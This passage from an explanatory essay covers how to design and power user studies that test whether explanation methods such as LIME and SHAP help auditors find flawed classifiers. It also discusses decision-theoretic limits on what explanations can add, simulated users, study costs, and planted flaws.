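where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With these numbers,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

Detecting a rise to 90% would take only about 200 decisions, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Only 180 of the 900 decisions would concern flawed classifiers, which is enough to detect a rise in the hit rate from 40% to 55%, but not a much smaller one.

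Decisions by the same person aren't independent, since some auditors are generally stricter or more skilled than others. If each auditor makes m decisions, and a share r of the variation in correctness comes from differences between auditors, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 30 decisions per auditor and r = 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so each condition needs about 2,200 decisions from 74 auditors. If three auditors made 300 decisions each, the factor would be nearly 16, and their 900 decisions would be equivalent to about 56 independent ones. More decisions from the same three people could never raise that number above 3/0.05 = 60.

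These figures assume that each auditor works in only one condition. The company needs fewer auditors if each works in every condition, because differences in general skill then largely cancel out. Classifiers also vary, so thousands of decisions about four of them would provide little evidence about a fifth. The analysis therefore has to treat both the auditors and the classifiers as samples.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies (88.1%) reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many observations a study needs.

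The company also needs to set a rule in advance for interpreting a result of "no significant difference". In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) decided beforehand that, at a baseline accuracy of 40%, they would count a change of up to about five percentage points either way as practically zero. They would accept that there was no effect only if the probability that it fell within this range was at least 95%.

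They applied this to written explanations of energy forecasts, with language models in place of human readers. The first experiment compared judgements made with the explanation and other supporting information against judgements with neither. Only 35% of the probability fell inside the range. The explanations had not clearly helped, but the experiment couldn't rule out a useful benefit. The paper's summary, that explanations "do not improve task accuracy", is therefore stronger than this result supports.

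### What an explanation could add at most

Before paying for a study, the company can estimate whether there is anything to gain. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose using decision theory to do this. Their method fits moderators better than auditors. A moderator sees a comment and the classifier's score, and decides whether to remove the comment.

Let u(a, s) be the payoff from action a when the truth is s, and let x be everything the moderator can see about the comment. Then

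R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

R_X = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | x] ]

Δ = R_X − R₀

R₀ is the best average payoff from taking the same action every time. R_X is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees x and knows exactly how likely each truth is given x. Guo and colleagues call the difference, Δ = R_X − R₀, the theoretic value of explanation.

The formula omits the explanation because a program computes it from the comment and the classifier's prediction, so it gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. It can only help real people use information they would otherwise miss, and even then they can't do better than R_X.

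Suppose 60% of the comments that reach a moderator are abusive and each correct decision is worth 1. Removing everything gives R₀ = 0.60. If an ideal decision-maker would be right 90% of the time, Δ is 0.30, but explanations can add at most 0.05 if moderators who see only the score are already right 85% of the time. If explanations achieved a fifth of that, accuracy would rise from 85% to 86%, and a study would need nearly 20,000 independent decisions per condition to detect the difference. The company could reasonably decide not to run the study.

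Guo and colleagues reanalysed two published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of Δ, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words, which served as a placebo, raised it by 7 (interval 3 to 10), so most of the benefit of highlighting may not have depended on which words were highlighted.

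In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether book and beer reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained, and concluded that their method would have predicted the failure.

That conclusion is a little generous, because they already knew how the experiment had turned out. And by their own theory, an explanation that conveys little by itself can still help people use the text better, so only the gap between R_X and people's unaided performance sets a firm limit.

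For the hotel reviews, that limit was too loose to be very useful. The published figures put Δ at about 0.5. Always giving the same answer is right at least half the time, so R_X must be close to 1, which means an ideal reader would almost never be wrong. The analysis also isn't direct evidence about LIME, because Guo and colleagues describe the highlighted words as LIME's but in their reconstruction used the ten words with the largest weights in a linear classifier.

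The method also has trouble with complex inputs. Because every comment or X-ray is unique, a naive estimate of R_X treats each one as perfectly informative. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar inputs into groups and checking the estimate on held-out data. But then the limit strictly applies only to people who see the grouped versions, which moderators don't.

The argument has to change for the auditors, because they don't know whether the classifier itself is flawed. Two classifiers can give a comment the same score for different reasons. LIME queries the classifier on altered copies of the comment, so its explanation can give an auditor information that isn't in the comment or the score. An upper limit on auditors' performance therefore has to account for everything they could learn by querying the classifier. That limit would probably be close to perfect performance, so it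 would rarely give the company a reason to cancel the test.

### Simulated users as a first screen

Replacing the auditors with a program is a cheaper way to screen methods for an audit. Chen and colleagues call this a simulated evaluation, or SimEval. The researcher generates many examples of what a participant would see, together with the right answers. The researcher then trains the program, called an agent, to predict the answers and tests it on new examples. If the agent does no better with explanations than without them, the explanations may not contain the information that people would need.

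One of their tests closely resembles an audit. The models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. In some models' training data, 10% of the high earners had their age replaced with the average, 38. The agent and 80 crowd workers, 20 in each condition, had to say whether a model was trained on the faulty data. Both received 1,000 explanations or predictions per model, which the workers saw as scatter plots.

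| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Generalised additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

A generalised additive model is a readable model with a separate curve for each feature. The agent's ranking matched people's, although the agent was far more accurate. People using LIME did no better than guessing.

The agent can also show how many explanations an auditor would need. With SHAP, its accuracy was 63% from one explanation, 84% from ten and 99.8% from a hundred. With LIME, its accuracy from ten explanations was only 57%. A company planning to show its auditors ten LIME explanations per classifier would learn, at almost no cost, that the plan needed improvement.

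LIME did help in the furniture task, where people were right 69.4% of the time with it and 48.6% with no explanation. SHAP didn't help. The agent had also picked LIME as the only promising method for this task. This is real evidence for LIME, but each piece of furniture had only two measurements, and people in pilot studies struggled with three or more.

An agent can overestimate or underestimate how useful an explanation is to people. It learns from many labelled examples, so it may exploit patterns that no person would notice. It also lacks common sense, so it has to learn from examples that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, while a person who sees the word at the top of a list knows this at once. A company that dropped LIME because an agent failed with it might be rejecting a method that people could use.

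Martin and colleagues tried simulated users on the fraud study. The simulated users did no better with any of the three explanation methods than with the fraud score alone, as with the real analysts. But the samples were small, and two imprecise experiments can easily both find no difference. On individual purchases with LIME, the simulated user predicted an analyst's decision no better than the fraud score did (0.675 versus 0.695, where 0.5 is guessing).

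The newest variant uses a language model that needs no training for the task. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 language models that can also read images take part in versions of five earlier studies with people. The average rank correlation between the models' and the people's rankings of the explanations was 0.65.

That is encouraging, but three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions correlates positively with the correct ordering half the time. In the study closest to an audit, where healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model, the average correlation was 0.57. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which did well on most of the other studies, scored −0.5 on it. None of the five studies tested whether participants could find an unknown flaw.

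Kenny and colleagues compare a simulated user to a badly calibrated thermometer, which can still tell which of two rooms is warmer. The ranking is safe if

|error₁ − error₂| < |true difference|

where each error is the gap between the language model's average result and people's average result for one explanation method. Simulated users are therefore most dependable when one method is far better than another. They are least dependable for small differences, which are also the ones that make studies with people so expensive.

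Text tasks can also leave explanations little room to help. The language models classified short biographies very well unaided, and they might do the same with abusive comments. Kenny and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests with people, which seems right. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey, also describes replacing people with simulations as unrealistic, because factors such as cognitive biases affect human decisions.

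### Is such a test too expensive?

Most of the cost would be the auditors' time, since engineers can train 200 small text classifiers automatically. Three conditions with 2,200 decisions each make 6,600 decisions. At ten minutes per decision and $60 an hour, the auditors' time would cost about $66,000. A large platform could easily afford that. A hospital might not be able to, and it would find it even harder to recruit over 200 radiologists.

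The cost depends heavily on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If the company would adopt LIME only for a ten-point gain in accuracy, the test would cost about $14,000 by the same calculation. Simulated users can also reduce the number of explanation methods that need the full test.

Organisations could also share the expense. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024) argues that social scientists run one experiment at a time and trust the publishing process to combine the results, which it does inefficiently, if at all. It proposes defining one large space of possible experiments and sampling from it. To test explanations, research groups could all draw from a common pool of sound and flawed classifiers. Almaatouq, who advocates this approach, acknowledges open questions about how to choose the dimensions of such a space and whether it would concentrate research in a few well-funded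 groups.

A company that doesn't have the resources for any of this can still run a small test, but it should limit its claims accordingly. A test with twenty auditors and one classifier can show whether LIME's charts confuse people, but not whether LIME improves audits.

### Do results transfer to other applications?

Even a perfect test on a single application, such as comment classification, cannot show whether explanations help with X-rays or loans. But if a test covers many randomly chosen tasks, it also measures how much the benefit varies between them. The more it varies, the riskier it is to generalise.

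Suppose LIME improves auditors' accuracy by four points on average across the tasks, and the true gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six points. The chance that LIME makes auditors less accurate on the next task from the list is then about 25%, so a company would want to check each new task. If the standard deviation were two points, the chance would be about 2%, and the company could adopt LIME everywhere.

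The calculation covers only tasks on the original list. A result from a list of English comments doesn't extend to medical images, so a hospital would need its own list. This limits what any one test can achieve, but the limit is much clearer than with a handful of demonstrations, where nobody can say what the tasks are a sample of.

### What planted flaws can still contribute

Planted flaws would still be useful even if every company kept good records of natural ones, because testers can control a flaw's strength only by planting it. Chen and colleagues planted a second kind of data error, in which two features carry the same information, and measured how often the agent detected it as they increased the share of the data affected.

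| Share of data affected | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 74.7% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| LIME | 56.7% | 57.3% | 54.5% | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| Predictions only | 57.6% | 56.6% | 53.7% | 55.2% | 58.8% |

Testing only at 90% would have made SHAP look almost infallible, but the full curve shows how much weaker it is on mild errors. Unlike a single demonstration, the curve also shows that LIME's problem here wasn't that the error was too weak, since the agent stayed close to guessing however strong the error became.

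Planting an obvious flaw in a classifier, such as by training it on photos where wolves always have snow behind them, is a quick way to reject explanation methods that miss the flaw. Passing this test proves much less than failing it, because engineers can plant only the flaws they think of.

After the test, the company could also occasionally slip a classifier with a planted flaw into the auditors' normal workload, making sure that none ever goes live. It could then measure how many the auditors catch when they are busy and don't know that anyone is testing them.
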